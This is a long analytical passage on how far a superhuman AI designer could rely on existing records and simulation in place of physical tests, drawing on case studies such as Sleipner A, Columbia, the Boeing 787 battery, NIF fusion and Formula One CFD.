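Everyone in this debate agrees that a designer needs some facts from the physical world, but they disagree about how many of those facts have already been recorded. If old papers and test reports contain most of them, as scientists' slowness to use CRISPR might suggest, then a better reader could make many new experiments unnecessary. But if the important facts are about new materials or the condition of a particular part, someone will have to measure them.

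People also disagree about whether anyone can compute the known laws accurately enough for real machines. Each simplification the designer can avoid means one less way for the model to miss an unexpected effect. If accurate calculations take too long, the designer has to simplify, and then needs some way to check whether the simplifications were safe.

Learned simulators might be a cheaper option, but only if they extrapolate. Waymo is betting that a network trained on videos from around the world can produce useful scenes its cars have never encountered. An engineer would need more than useful scenes, because a learned simulator of a turbine blade has to predict the right stresses in conditions outside its training range.

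AI checks also may not be independent of one another. A designer could ask a thousand AI reviewers to look for failures missing from its list, but if they all learned from the same records, they may all miss the same failures.

People who agree that some tests are unavoidable can still disagree about how much delay they would cause. That depends on how long each test takes, how many have to wait for earlier results, and whether the AI needs the tests to become more capable.

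## Could better reasoning have prevented past engineering failures?

Engineering accidents are good evidence of how much a designer could learn from existing records, because investigators collect what the designers knew and what they could have looked up. We can then ask what a better thinker would have done with that information.

An ideal reasoner is the superhuman designer described earlier, assumed to make no mistakes in logic or arithmetic and given only the records that existed on the day of a decision. In some cases it could have calculated that the design would fail. In others it would have found a warning, but somebody would have had to measure how serious the danger was. Sometimes the fact that decided the outcome wasn't in any record.

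The four failures below include examples of all these possibilities. People can reasonably disagree about how to classify the failures, and four cases are far too few to show how common each possibility is.

### Sleipner A: an error that a hand calculation could find

Sleipner A was to be a Norwegian gas platform on a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991, its builders were letting water into the base to lower it in a fjord near Stavanger, in preparation for fitting the deck, when a wall gave way and the base sank. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the total economic loss was about $700 million. The failure began in a tricell, the triangular space where three of the base's round cells meet. The designers had calculated the stresses with a finite element program, but their mesh was too coarse there, so the computed shear stress (the stress that makes one part of a wall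 slide past the next) was 47% too low. NAFEMS (2016) puts the error at about 45%. Either way, the real stress was more than 1.8 times the computed one.

Because the computed shear was low, the designers left out stirrups, the steel bars that tie a wall together through its thickness. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* estimates that the tricell could have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall or some of the other bars had been half a metre longer.

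An ideal reasoner could have found the error without a finer mesh. Seawater filled the tricell through openings at the top and pushed on its walls. At a depth of 65 metres, the pressure is

1,025 × 9.81 × 65 ≈ 650,000 newtons per square metre

Suppose a strip of wall one metre high has water on one side and air on the other, and spans four metres between its supports, a round number for illustration. The water pushes on the strip with 2.6 million newtons. If the strip is symmetrical, each end has to carry half of that, or 1.3 million. A program that gives only 0.7 million at each end must be wrong, because nothing else holds the strip in place.

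A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 or so, though the analysts already knew where it had failed. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, also commissioned a physical test. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that a full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

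Sleipner A therefore belongs with the failures that someone could have computed. The strongest objection is that a wall's strength is harder to calculate than the load on it. Thick concrete fails in shear at a lower stress than thin concrete, and a separate investigation estimated that this effect reduced the wall's shear capacity by about 40%. Engineers knew about the effect from laboratory tests, so the reasoner would have needed old measurements to predict the depth at which the wall would fail. It could have rejected the design without that prediction, because the mistake in the load was enough. Ivar (1997) attributes the loss to the combination of inaccurate analysis and poorly arranged reinforcement, and a careful reader of the drawings could have caught both errors.

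### The Millennium Bridge: a known effect of unknown size

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* estimates that around 100,000 people came that day, with at most 2,000 on the bridge at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that people struggled to keep their balance, and the bridge closed two days later. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes the research the bridge's engineers did afterwards and the repair based on it.

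When a deck moves sideways, the people on it adjust their steps to stay upright, and in doing so they push it further the way it is already going. The engineers found that each person's push was roughly proportional to the deck's sideways speed. Call the constant of proportionality k. The deck also has some damping, which takes energy out of the motion. The sway grows if the crowd puts in energy faster than the damping removes it. For people spread evenly along a simple span, this happens when their number N exceeds

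N = 8πζfM / k

where M is the effective moving mass of the span and f is the number of sways per second. The damping ratio ζ is the actual damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop the deck from swinging back and forth.

Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gives a measured damping of about 1%. With that damping, and the engineers' value for k of about 300 newtons for each metre per second, the limit for an imaginary span with an effective mass of 100 tonnes that sways once a second is 84 people. The limit would be about 250 if k were 100, and 25 if k were 1,000. A designer can calculate the mass and frequency from drawings, but k depends on how people walk, so somebody had to measure it.

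The same article was wrong to call the effect previously unrecognised, because Fujino and colleagues had published a study in 1993 of people walking in step on a crowded footbridge that swayed sideways. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, says more accurately that the effect was on record but not well known. An ideal reasoner would have read the 1993 study and worried about any long, lightly damped footbridge likely to attract crowds. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, many other bridges would move in the same way under similar crowds, so the unusual shape of this one did not cause the movement.

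Tests with people walking on the Millennium Bridge established how large the effect was. On one span the sway stayed small until there were about 160 walkers, then grew quickly. The engineers fitted dampers, and about 2,000 people walked across in a final test before the bridge reopened in 2002. Engineers don't have to repeat all this for every new bridge, because Low and Burnton (2004), in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, turned the results into a design method for other footbridges.

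It may have been possible to work out k beforehand. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* derives a critical number of walkers from equations of motion, and its predictions closely match the tests on the bridge. Engineers at the University of Bristol later explained the effect by how people keep their balance. They assumed that walkers on a swaying deck choose where to put each foot by the same rule as on solid ground, according to Innovations Report's *Why did the London Millennium Bridge 'wobble'?* If researchers had measured that rule well enough by 2000, an ideal reasoner might have made the same calculation. But both analyses came after the tests, when the researchers knew what they had to explain.

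A reasoner might also have worked backwards from the 1993 study. The mass, frequency and damping of a bridge that swayed, together with the number of people on it, give a minimum value for k. That isn't enough to choose the dampers, since the true value could be higher, but a designer could have left a generous margin. So the Millennium Bridge is a borderline case between failures that could have been predicted from existing data and failures that needed a new measurement to predict.

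### Columbia: nobody had fired foam at the wing panel

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. While it was still in orbit, Boeing's engineers had estimated the damage with Crater, a model fitted to earlier impact tests, and presented the results in a set of slides (Boeing, 2003). The engineers assumed the foam measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches. The foam pieces in the tests behind Crater were about 3 cubic inches, so the assumed piece was about 640 times as large.

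Crater predicted that the foam would strip several heat-resistant tiles down to their dense bottom layer. The slides played this down because the model was supposed to overstate damage, but nobody had a good reason to expect it to do so this far outside the range of the tests.

Crater was also a poor guide to the part that broke, the front edge of the wing. That edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard, heat-resistant material that behaves differently from tile. According to Today, a member of the official inquiry looked for records of NASA testing foam against RCC panels and found none. NASA had twice fired small pellets at the panels to imitate tiny meteorites. Boeing's engineers admitted that the conditions were "significantly outside the test database", but still told NASA's managers that the panels could withstand impacts at angles of at least 15 degrees.

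An ideal reasoner would have known that the foam was dangerous. The block that investigators used later weighed 0.76 kilograms and hit at 237 metres per second, which gives an energy of

½ × 0.76 × 237² ≈ 21,000 joules

The foam hit with about the energy of a one-tonne car moving at 23 kilometres per hour. The original specification for the panels required almost no impact resistance, so it gave engineers no reason to be confident that the panels would survive. But whether a panel breaks also depends on how the foam crushes, where it hits and how cracks grow in the panel, and engineers knew little about any of these at the time.

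The physical tests came after the accident. In June 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foam Test Shows Impact Doomed Columbia* (2003), engineers fired a 1.6-pound block of foam into a panel at 768 feet per second. It left a crack that they first measured at about 3 inches, though SpaceRef gives a later measurement of about 5.5 inches. On 7 July they fired a similar block only about 1% faster at a different panel, and Warwick reports that it made a hole 16 inches square. That test convinced the investigators that they had found the direct cause of the accident. The difference between the two results shows how much detail a simulation would have needed to predict the damage.

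Analysis still helped. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) hired a research institute to model the impact independently, and the model helped set the conditions for the tests. Other engineers later set out to build and validate a finite element model of the wing edge so they could study strikes from other debris. Once engineers had good measurements of the foam and the panels, they could calculate much more.

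The ideal reasoner could not have determined during the flight whether the wing had a hole, but it would have known to ask for pictures of the wing, which would have shown its condition far better than any simulation. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA staff made three separate requests for such pictures in orbit, and that the inquiry counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

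The Columbia accident can be counted as a failure that came with a warning, though someone still had to measure how serious the danger was. Boeing had put its doubts in writing, and NASA had known about falling foam for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticized NASA for relying on past success when it should have run tests to find out why the shuttle wasn't performing as required. It is almost as reasonable to say that the deciding fact was in no record, since nobody had ever tested foam against these panels.

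### The Boeing 787: a failure rate taken from other batteries

The 787 was the first large airliner expected to carry permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. On 7 January 2013 one of them caught fire in a parked plane in Boston, and nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan. In both cases, at least one of the battery's eight cells had vented, meaning that its safety valve burst and released hot gas and fluid. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the official US inquiry report, states that Boeing had expected a cell to vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

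The prediction came from a different product. GS Yuasa, the battery's maker, had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar construction in service and knew of no failures among them. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) explains that the company turned this record into a failure rate at a confidence level of 60%. With no failures in a total time T, the usual upper limit on the rate at confidence level C is

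−ln(1 − C) / T

The Japanese investigators thought the company should have used a confidence level of at least 90%. At 95%, the limit on the predicted failure rate would have been 3.3 times as high, or about one failure in 3 million hours. But the fleet's actual rate was one in 26,000 hours, more than 380 times the prediction, so the choice of confidence level explains little of the error. The bigger mistake was to assume that cells on an airliner would fail as rarely as cells in industrial use. NTSB investigators found no documented comparison of how cells were charged and discharged in the two settings, or of their operating conditions.

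An ideal reasoner would have rejected the number before the plane entered service. Besides the missing comparison, it would have noticed that two development batteries had already failed. One burned in November 2006 while a supplier was charging it for a test, and a cell in another vented in July 2009 during a test of the plane's electrical system. The engineers redesigned the battery after each failure and removed some of the causes, but two failures in development are still hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 10 million hours.

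Better reasoning would also have cast doubt on a test that Boeing relied on. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit inside it. That cell vented but the others didn't, and Boeing concluded that such a failure wouldn't spread. But the battery was an early version, it wasn't connected to the ground wire used on the plane, and it was well below its maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). A later test for the NTSB showed that the cells could begin to heat themselves at 144°F.

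After the fires, both inquiries repeated the nail test. In the American tests, a hot battery without a ground wire lost all its cells, but in a cool battery with the wire only the pierced cell vented. In Japan, the failure spread between cells in both tests with the ground wire, at 158°F and at 86°F (30°C), but not in a test at 86°F without it. Sparks from the test equipment started flames in the two grounded tests, which makes the results harder to interpret, though the investigators saw heat spreading between cells before the flames appeared. The tests showed that one cell's failure could destroy the battery. The reasoner could have pointed out that the 2006 test was too easy, but would have had trouble predicting which combinations of heat and wiring would let the failure spread.

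Nobody has conclusively explained how the original short circuit began. The Japanese investigators considered lithium deposits that can form when a cold battery charges, metal scraps left inside during manufacture, and damage to the thin film between the electrodes. They suspected that cold weather played a part, because all the incidents, including another in 2014, happened in January. When regulators approved the plane in 2011, no record showed how often such a short circuit would occur. The investigators could not identify the mechanism even with damaged and intact cells to examine, so it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted its frequency from documents.

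But Boeing didn't need that fact to make the battery safer. It put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a sealed steel box with a duct leading outside the plane. When a cell vented at Narita airport in January 2014, the box kept the fluid out of the cabin and the duct carried it outside. This is the kind of design Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, one that works whichever explanation is right. A cautious reasoner could have proposed such a box from the start and accepted the extra weight, although Boeing still tested the new design before passengers flew with it. On that view, better reasoning could have prevented the danger even though it couldn't have predicted the failure.

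### What the reasoner could have done without a prediction

The 787 shows why predicting a failure and preventing it are different problems. The ideal reasoner could have predicted only Sleipner A's failure with much confidence. In the other cases, it would have seen that the evidence was too weak to support the decision, and could then have asked for a measurement or added a margin of safety.

Most of the measurements would have been small compared with the projects. A test with a few hundred walkers costs little next to a bridge, and piercing a hot battery that has the right wire is no harder than piercing a cool one that lacks it. This supports the view that an AI designer would need far fewer tests than people do because it could tell which ones mattered, but it is weaker support for the view that it could do without tests.

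Physical evidence can mislead too. The 2006 nail test was falsely reassuring because it left out conditions that mattered. NASA may have come to ignore foam strikes because it had seen so many harmless ones, a member of the inquiry told The Washington Times (2003). An ideal reasoner would have been less reassured by both, since a mild test or a run of luck is weak evidence about a worse case.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

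Warnings look clearer after an accident, when we know which ones mattered. Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, found the official summary "astonishing" and pointed out that the battery held 2.2 kilowatt-hours of energy, which it could release quickly. That much energy justified caution, but by 2011 people were driving electric cars whose batteries held about ten times as much, so no one could have predicted from the figure alone that this battery would burn.

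IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Raps Some Knuckles With Boeing Battery-Fire Report* quotes a battery expert who was troubled that GS Yuasa rejected nearly 1% of its cells. The company had said only that it rejected less than 1%, and rejected cells don't reach a plane. Before the fires, someone could have read the same number as a sign that the inspections worked.

The Columbia tests better show what people could foresee. In May 2003, three months after the accident, the first foam tests had done little damage to the tiles, and the panel tests had not begun. Scott Hubbard, a member of the inquiry, told reporters, "I don't think we know at this point what we might find", according to The Washington Times (2003). Some investigators expected worse damage than the June test produced, and the damage in July was so severe that it surprised the testers. They misjudged the tests in both directions even though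 they knew the shuttle had been lost.

Accounts written after an accident usually mention only the warnings that mattered, but to judge those warnings fairly, we would also need to count the ones that turned out to be harmless. Suppose a project has 1,000 unresolved concerns, two of them fatal. A very good reasoner might recognize both and dismiss 95% of the harmless ones, but that would still leave about 50 false alarms. It could resolve some with more calculation but would have to test others.

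A list of accidents also leaves out the faults that tests caught in time, which makes tests look less useful than they are. The 787 inquiry recorded a few. The fire in 2006 led the engineers to add protection against abnormal charging, and the venting in 2009 led them to prevent two other dangerous kinds of charging. That September, batteries leaked fluid in two more tests, and the engineers improved the seals on the case. Few people outside the project would have heard of these tests if the battery hadn't later failed in service.

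The Columbia inquiry happened to find another example. When the shuttle's booster rockets separated, devices called bolt catchers caught pieces of the bolts that had held the rockets in place. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA had approved the catchers by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical ones, without testing the actual hardware. When the investigators ordered tests, the catchers fell short of the required strength. They hadn't caused the accident, but without the inquiry the fault might have stayed hidden for years.

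The list also leaves out successful simulations, because structures that hold up don't prompt inquiries, and this makes simulation look worse than it is. Before Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors had built about ten concrete platforms of the same general type with the help of computer analysis, and none of them sank while the builders were preparing to fit the deck.

The list of accidents can be misleading because it leaves out the cases where the simulation or the tests worked. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 designs and the simulation is wrong about ten. Tests catch nine of those, and the tenth causes an accident. The simulation was right 99% of the time and the tests caught 90% of its mistakes, but we can't calculate either percentage from the list, which includes only the one case where both failed.

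So we can't estimate from the four failures how often a superhuman designer would need a physical test. A few clear examples are enough, though, to support the claim that some real failures depended on facts nobody had measured. To estimate the frequency, we would need to follow whole groups of projects, including successful ones. The most informative would be those whose designers chose in advance to run few tests.

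## What happened when designers relied on simulation with few tests

Some designers have relied on simulation with few full tests, because the tests cost too much, a government had stopped them, or the designer thought he could do without them. Four well-known projects of this kind can't give us a failure rate, but they include successes. They also help separate two things that are easy to confuse: how good a simulator is, and how close a new design is to conditions that somebody has already tested.

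### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The inside of the can gives off X-rays, which burn away the outer part of a capsule of hydrogen fuel about two millimetres wide. The rest of the capsule's shell flies inwards and squeezes the fuel until it fuses. The capsule ignites if the fusion heats the fuel enough for the reaction to spread through it.

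From 2010 to 2012, Livermore tried to ignite a capsule it had designed largely by simulation. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* counts 37 experiments with frozen fuel. The best fusion codes had predicted that the capsules would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially, according to *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Crandall's 2012 summary of outside experts' opinions for the US Department of Energy. The best shots scored about 0.1 on the campaign's own scale, where 1 meant an even chance of releasing more than a megajoule.

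The reviewers blamed the models because the laser worked well. Lindl, Moses and colleagues (2012) reported in *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* that fusion yields were three to five times lower than calculated, even after they had adjusted the simulations to match the measured motion of the shell.

One problem was that the X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than the simulations predicted. To match the measurements, modelers had to change the simulated X-ray flux by up to 60%. Then physicists improved their description of how the plastic shell responds to pressure, and the correction fell to about 20%. Much of the apparent error in the X-rays had come from the description of the plastic. The beam modelers risked the same mistake when they attributed all the unexplained deflection to the support.

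Plastic from the shell also mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The design assumed that the X-rays could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before the mixing became a problem, but Crandall reports that yields dropped sharply below about 0.40 milligrams. The trouble began when the shell moved faster than 300 kilometres per second, short of the goal of 370. At 300, each gram of shell carries only about two-thirds of the intended kinetic energy.

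The compressed fuel was also uneven, probably thicker at the poles than around the equator. The shell has to shrink to about a thirtieth of its starting radius, so if one side travels 1% further than the other, the difference is about 29% of the final radius. *Drive Asymmetry and the Origin of Turbulence in an ICF Implosion* (2012) found in simulations that even small asymmetries could push fingers of cold fuel into the hot centre. The shape was also hard to measure. According to *Numerical Modeling of the Sensitivity of X-Ray Driven Implosions* (2012), one kind of distortion could look like another in the X-ray images, so a team that corrected the shape it saw might correct the wrong distortion.

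The campaign's designers were extrapolating with good codes. Lindl and colleagues found that the codes correctly predicted how the shell's speed depended on how much of it had burned away. But researchers had developed and tested the models on lasers with almost 100 times less energy than NIF. A National Research Council panel also wrote in *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) that the treatment of how laser light interacts with hot gas in the can was "poorly validated".

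An ideal reasoner would have noticed the hundredfold gap, as Livermore's scientists did. It would have had more trouble predicting which part of the physics would go wrong, which Lindl and colleagues say nobody could have known in advance. The usual remedy is a larger safety margin, such as a thicker shell, but a thicker shell takes more energy to accelerate, and some reviewers doubted that NIF had enough energy for any design to work.

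Ignition took about another decade. The American Institute of Physics reports that in May 2016 the government was still asking whether NIF could ignite a capsule in its existing form. *Influence of mass ablation on ignition and burn propagation* (2022) compares three later shots, which used shells of dense carbon. They released 0.048 megajoules in 2017, 0.17 in February 2021 and 1.39 in August 2021, when a capsule ignited for the first time. In December 2022, a shot released more energy than the laser had delivered. Simulations helped researchers understand these shots, but modelers tuned the simulations to measurements from related experiments.

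NIF now ignites capsules routinely, but its simulators still need tuning. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) reports that fusion peaks 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than simulated. A shell moving at 370 kilometres per second covers 0.15 to 0.26 millimetres in that time. To find the cause, researchers have gone back to smaller, simpler targets and are gradually adding complications. Livermore reached ignition by reasoning about full-scale data that didn't exist in 2010, without a simulator that could reliably predict the whole process from known laws.

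### The nuclear stockpile

The United States carried out its 1,030th and last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to assess the stockpile every year without explosive testing. NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, by a former chief scientist of the agency responsible, describes how they combine computer simulation, experiments, inspection of parts and engineering review. Some of the experiments use plutonium but stop short of a nuclear explosion.

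When the program began, it was unclear whether the approach would succeed, or for how long, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider 30 years later*. By 2015, officials said they understood the weapons better than they had during the years of testing, as Physics Today reported in *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015).

Livermore works on both weapons and laser fusion, so NIF's failure raised the question of whether the weapon codes were also unreliable. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) quotes Christopher Deeney, a senior official at the agency that oversees both programs. He admitted that the fusion codes had predicted poorly, but said that the laboratories could check the weapon codes against the many past nuclear tests. The fusion team had no full-scale tests to check its codes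 against when it started.

A simulator can carry forward the value of past tests in this way. The beam example shows how. Once engineers have measured the flexibility of the support, they can use it for other beams. Suppose they attach a one-metre beam to the same kind of support, with a bending moment of 1,000 newton-metres at the wall. The support's flexibility lowers the tip by

8.404 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 × 1 = 0.00084 metres

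or 0.84 mm. Nobody has to test the new beam to learn this. But the old measurement helps only because the new beam shares its support with the old ones. If the engineers change the support, they need a new measurement or a theory that connects the two.

The stockpile suits this method because the laboratories mostly maintain designs they tested before 1992. Their main concern is whether aging or replacement parts have changed a weapon enough to matter. Better reasoning about old tests has also reduced the number of adjustable values that only an explosion could set. A superhuman designer might learn still more from the same records, but those records would be much less useful for a design unlike any they cover.

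The accuracy of the weapon simulators is hard to judge because nobody has checked a recent assessment with an explosive test. Experiments at NIF showed that the fusion codes were wrong. The evidence for the weapon codes is how well they reproduce old tests and smaller experiments, along with the judgement of people who mostly work within the program. In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2010 report by Congress's auditors, officials said that only ignition experiments could address some important uncertainties. So the stockpile is good evidence that old tests can stay useful for decades, but weaker evidence that simulation could have replaced them.

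### Computer chips

A chip designer usually starts with physics that is well inside the tested range. Manufacturers measure transistors from each production process and fit their simulation models to the results. The new part is how the designer connects the transistors, and a program can check that before anyone makes the chip.

Even so, the first version rarely goes into production unchanged. Siemens, which sells chip-checking software, and Wilson Research Group surveyed 604 people for the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens says that of the 320 who worked on chips that need their own manufacturing run, only 5% reported success with the first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was about 24% in 2022 and had been around 30% for most of the previous twenty years. However, Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so figures from before then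 aren't directly comparable (*Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*).

The low number doesn't mean that 95% of first chips are useless. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, says that some large chipmakers plan for up to four more versions. They treat the first chip partly as a test, which makes sense because a real chip runs much faster than a simulation of one. If a chip runs at two billion cycles per second and a detailed simulation runs at a thousand, simulating one second of the chip's operation would take about 23 days. Special hardware can speed up the simulation, but some faults appear only after the real chip has run real software for a while.

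Most of the known causes are errors in the design or its specification, not missing physics. SemiWiki reports that about half of the failures in the 2022 survey came from errors in logic or function. Schirrmeister says that 70% of repeat versions result from design errors due to specification changes. The 70% figure may combine two causes, because Siemens' *Part 12* (2022), which presents the survey results, discusses design errors separately from changing or incorrect specifications.

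A superhuman designer should be able to avoid many of these errors by making fewer logical mistakes and using more formal verification, in which a program proves that a design has a stated property for every possible input. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods needed fewer new versions in the 2024 survey, though this may be because better-funded teams are more likely to use those methods. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and to get it right the designer may have to ask customers what they want.

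Other failures have more to do with the physical chip. Analog circuits, which use continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, are sensitive to small differences between transistors. In 2022, Siemens found failures from badly tuned analog circuits in almost every generation of manufacturing process, including old ones. The most advanced processes accounted for only about 16% of cases, so unfamiliar physics in tiny transistors can't be the main explanation.

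In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Siemens' chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, says logic errors remain a major cause of failure, while respondents also report problems with firmware, power and timing. He warns that the survey doesn't show why first-time success has fallen. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product can fail even when every part of the chip has passed its checks, because the parts interact in ways no team has tested.

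Chips therefore give mixed evidence about whether designers need physical tests. Human designers clearly still do, but mostly to find mistakes that someone could in principle have found by computation. The simulated physics is reliable because manufacturers keep taking measurements, and a superhuman designer would depend on those measurements too.

### A racing car without a wind tunnel

In 2010, the new Virgin Racing team entered Formula One with the VR-01, which Nick Wirth had designed without a wind tunnel. He worked out the airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a kind of conventional solver. Every other team combined simulation with wind-tunnel tests of scale models, according to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010). The VR-01 still underwent physical tests. It had passed most of the compulsory crash tests by December 2009, according to Pitpass' *Wirth Research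 breaks new ground in design of Virgin F1 car* (2009), and it ran on a track before the season.

Wirth had reason to trust his method. In Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?*, he describes a sports car that his company developed with both CFD and a wind tunnel for the 2008 American season. On the track, the car performed better than the tunnel had predicted and closer to the CFD results. Wind tunnels also have errors, because Formula One teams test models at no more than 60% of full size and rarely have room to put another car in front.

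Virgin finished last of the 12 teams. Wirth still called the CFD a success, but admitted that moving from covered wheels to open ones had been a "monumental task". An exposed wheel leaves a large turbulent wake that affects the air reaching the rest of the car. Pat Symonds, a former technical head of the Renault team, thought wind tunnels were still better than CFD for turbulent flow, but Wirth disagreed. Wirth had also worked on IndyCars, which have open wheels, but there he was modifying an existing car.

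The result is weak evidence against CFD. Virgin's budget was only 45 million euros, while even midfield teams spent £10–15 million a year on wind tunnels alone. The VR-01's fuel tank was too small for some races, a flaw unrelated to airflow. All three of that year's new teams finished without a point, including Lotus, whose head, Tony Fernandes, had insisted that a team needs a wind tunnel (SHINE, *Virgin's chief designer has no time for tunnel vision*). Racing is also an unusually strict test, because an excellently engineered car may still start near the back if it laps 3% slower than the leader.

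Wirth's next car didn't close the gap, and in June 2011 the team parted with him and gave up designing by CFD alone. By then he had a full season of data from an open-wheel Formula One car, so a lack of earlier measurements can't be the whole explanation. The simulator may have been too inaccurate, or the team may have been too poor to make good use of it. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a rich team to try the same method.

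## Whether known physical laws can be computed accurately enough

The equations for the air around Virgin's car had been in print since the 1840s. No computer in 2010 could solve them in full for a car at racing speed, so Wirth had to use an approximation. A designer can know a law exactly and still be unable to compute a result from it in a reasonable time. This matters much more for some problems than for others. Electrons in crystals are a good first example, because physicists have worked on them for decades.

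### Calculating a band gap

Many crystalline materials have a range of energies that no electron in them can have. The width of that range is the band gap, measured in electronvolts (eV). It largely determines the colour of an LED, the light a solar cell can absorb and how well a transistor switches. For example, an LED with a gap of 2.7 eV emits blue light, with a wavelength of about 1,240 / 2.7 ≈ 460 nanometres.

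Suppose a designer wants to know the gap of a new crystal to within 1% without making it. In principle the designer needs only Schrödinger's equation, which dates from 1926. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because the electrons repel one another, a program can't treat them one at a time. If it divides space into K points in each direction, the wavefunction of N electrons has

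K³ᴺ

values. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each direction, the program would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

That rules out storing the wavefunction as a table, but there are other ways to approach the equation. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. The replacement is exact in principle, but nobody knows the form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional. The simplest guess, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. A slower method, GW, also calculates how nearby electrons shift and partly cancel the repulsion between any two electrons.

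Computing time typically grows as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of electrons. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a machine with 128 processor cores, and the two methods differ only in the power of N, GW takes 100 minutes. With ten times as many electrons, LDA takes 1,000 times as long as before and GW takes 10,000 times as long.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
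| 1,000 | 16.7 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

A perfect crystal repeats itself, so the program has to model only the electrons in one repeating unit, often fewer than 100. It has to model thousands when something breaks the pattern, such as the impurity atoms and the boundaries between materials that transistors depend on.

The powers of N in this calculation depend on the algorithm. Physicists have written versions of GW whose running time grows as N³, and at that rate the last entry in the table would fall from 19,000 years to about 190. Finding better algorithms takes only reasoning, so a superhuman designer might make a lot of progress here.

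A faster computer wouldn't remove the errors that come from the approximations. In 2006, van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. LDA often gave half the measured gap or less. A quick version of GW still missed some gaps by 20% or more. The full version was much closer, but still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. Part of the error for diamond comes from physics the calculation leaves out. It holds the atoms still, but in a real diamond they vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers the gap by about a third of an electronvolt, or 6%.

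So these methods couldn't guarantee accuracy within 1% for an arbitrary crystal, no matter how long they ran. Even a perfect method would give the gap of an ideal crystal and leave out the impurities in a particular piece.

### Turbulence

Fast-moving air forms large eddies, which break up into smaller ones until the air's own friction smooths them out. The range of sizes depends on the Reynolds number,

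Re = UL / ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L the size of the object, and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. The ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest grows as Re to the power 3/4, according to a derivation in *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020). A mesh that captures every eddy needs that many more points in each of three directions, and the number of time steps grows in about the same way. The total work therefore grows as

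(Re^(3/4))⁴ = Re³

*Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) gives a more careful estimate for air flowing along a flat plate. With a mesh that becomes coarser away from the surface, where the smallest eddies are larger, the amount of computing grows as Re^2.91. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number (Re) therefore takes about 810 times as much computing. If computers double in power every two years, they would take about 19 years to become that much more powerful.

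Industrial flows can have Reynolds numbers of around a billion. By Yang and Griffin's formulas, simulating the flow over a plate at that value would need more than 100 trillion mesh points, and about 16 million time steps for the air to cross the plate once. By comparison, *Computational advances and challenges in simulations of turbulence and star formation* (2025) cites a very large turbulence simulation with 12,288 cells in each direction, or 1.9 trillion altogether.

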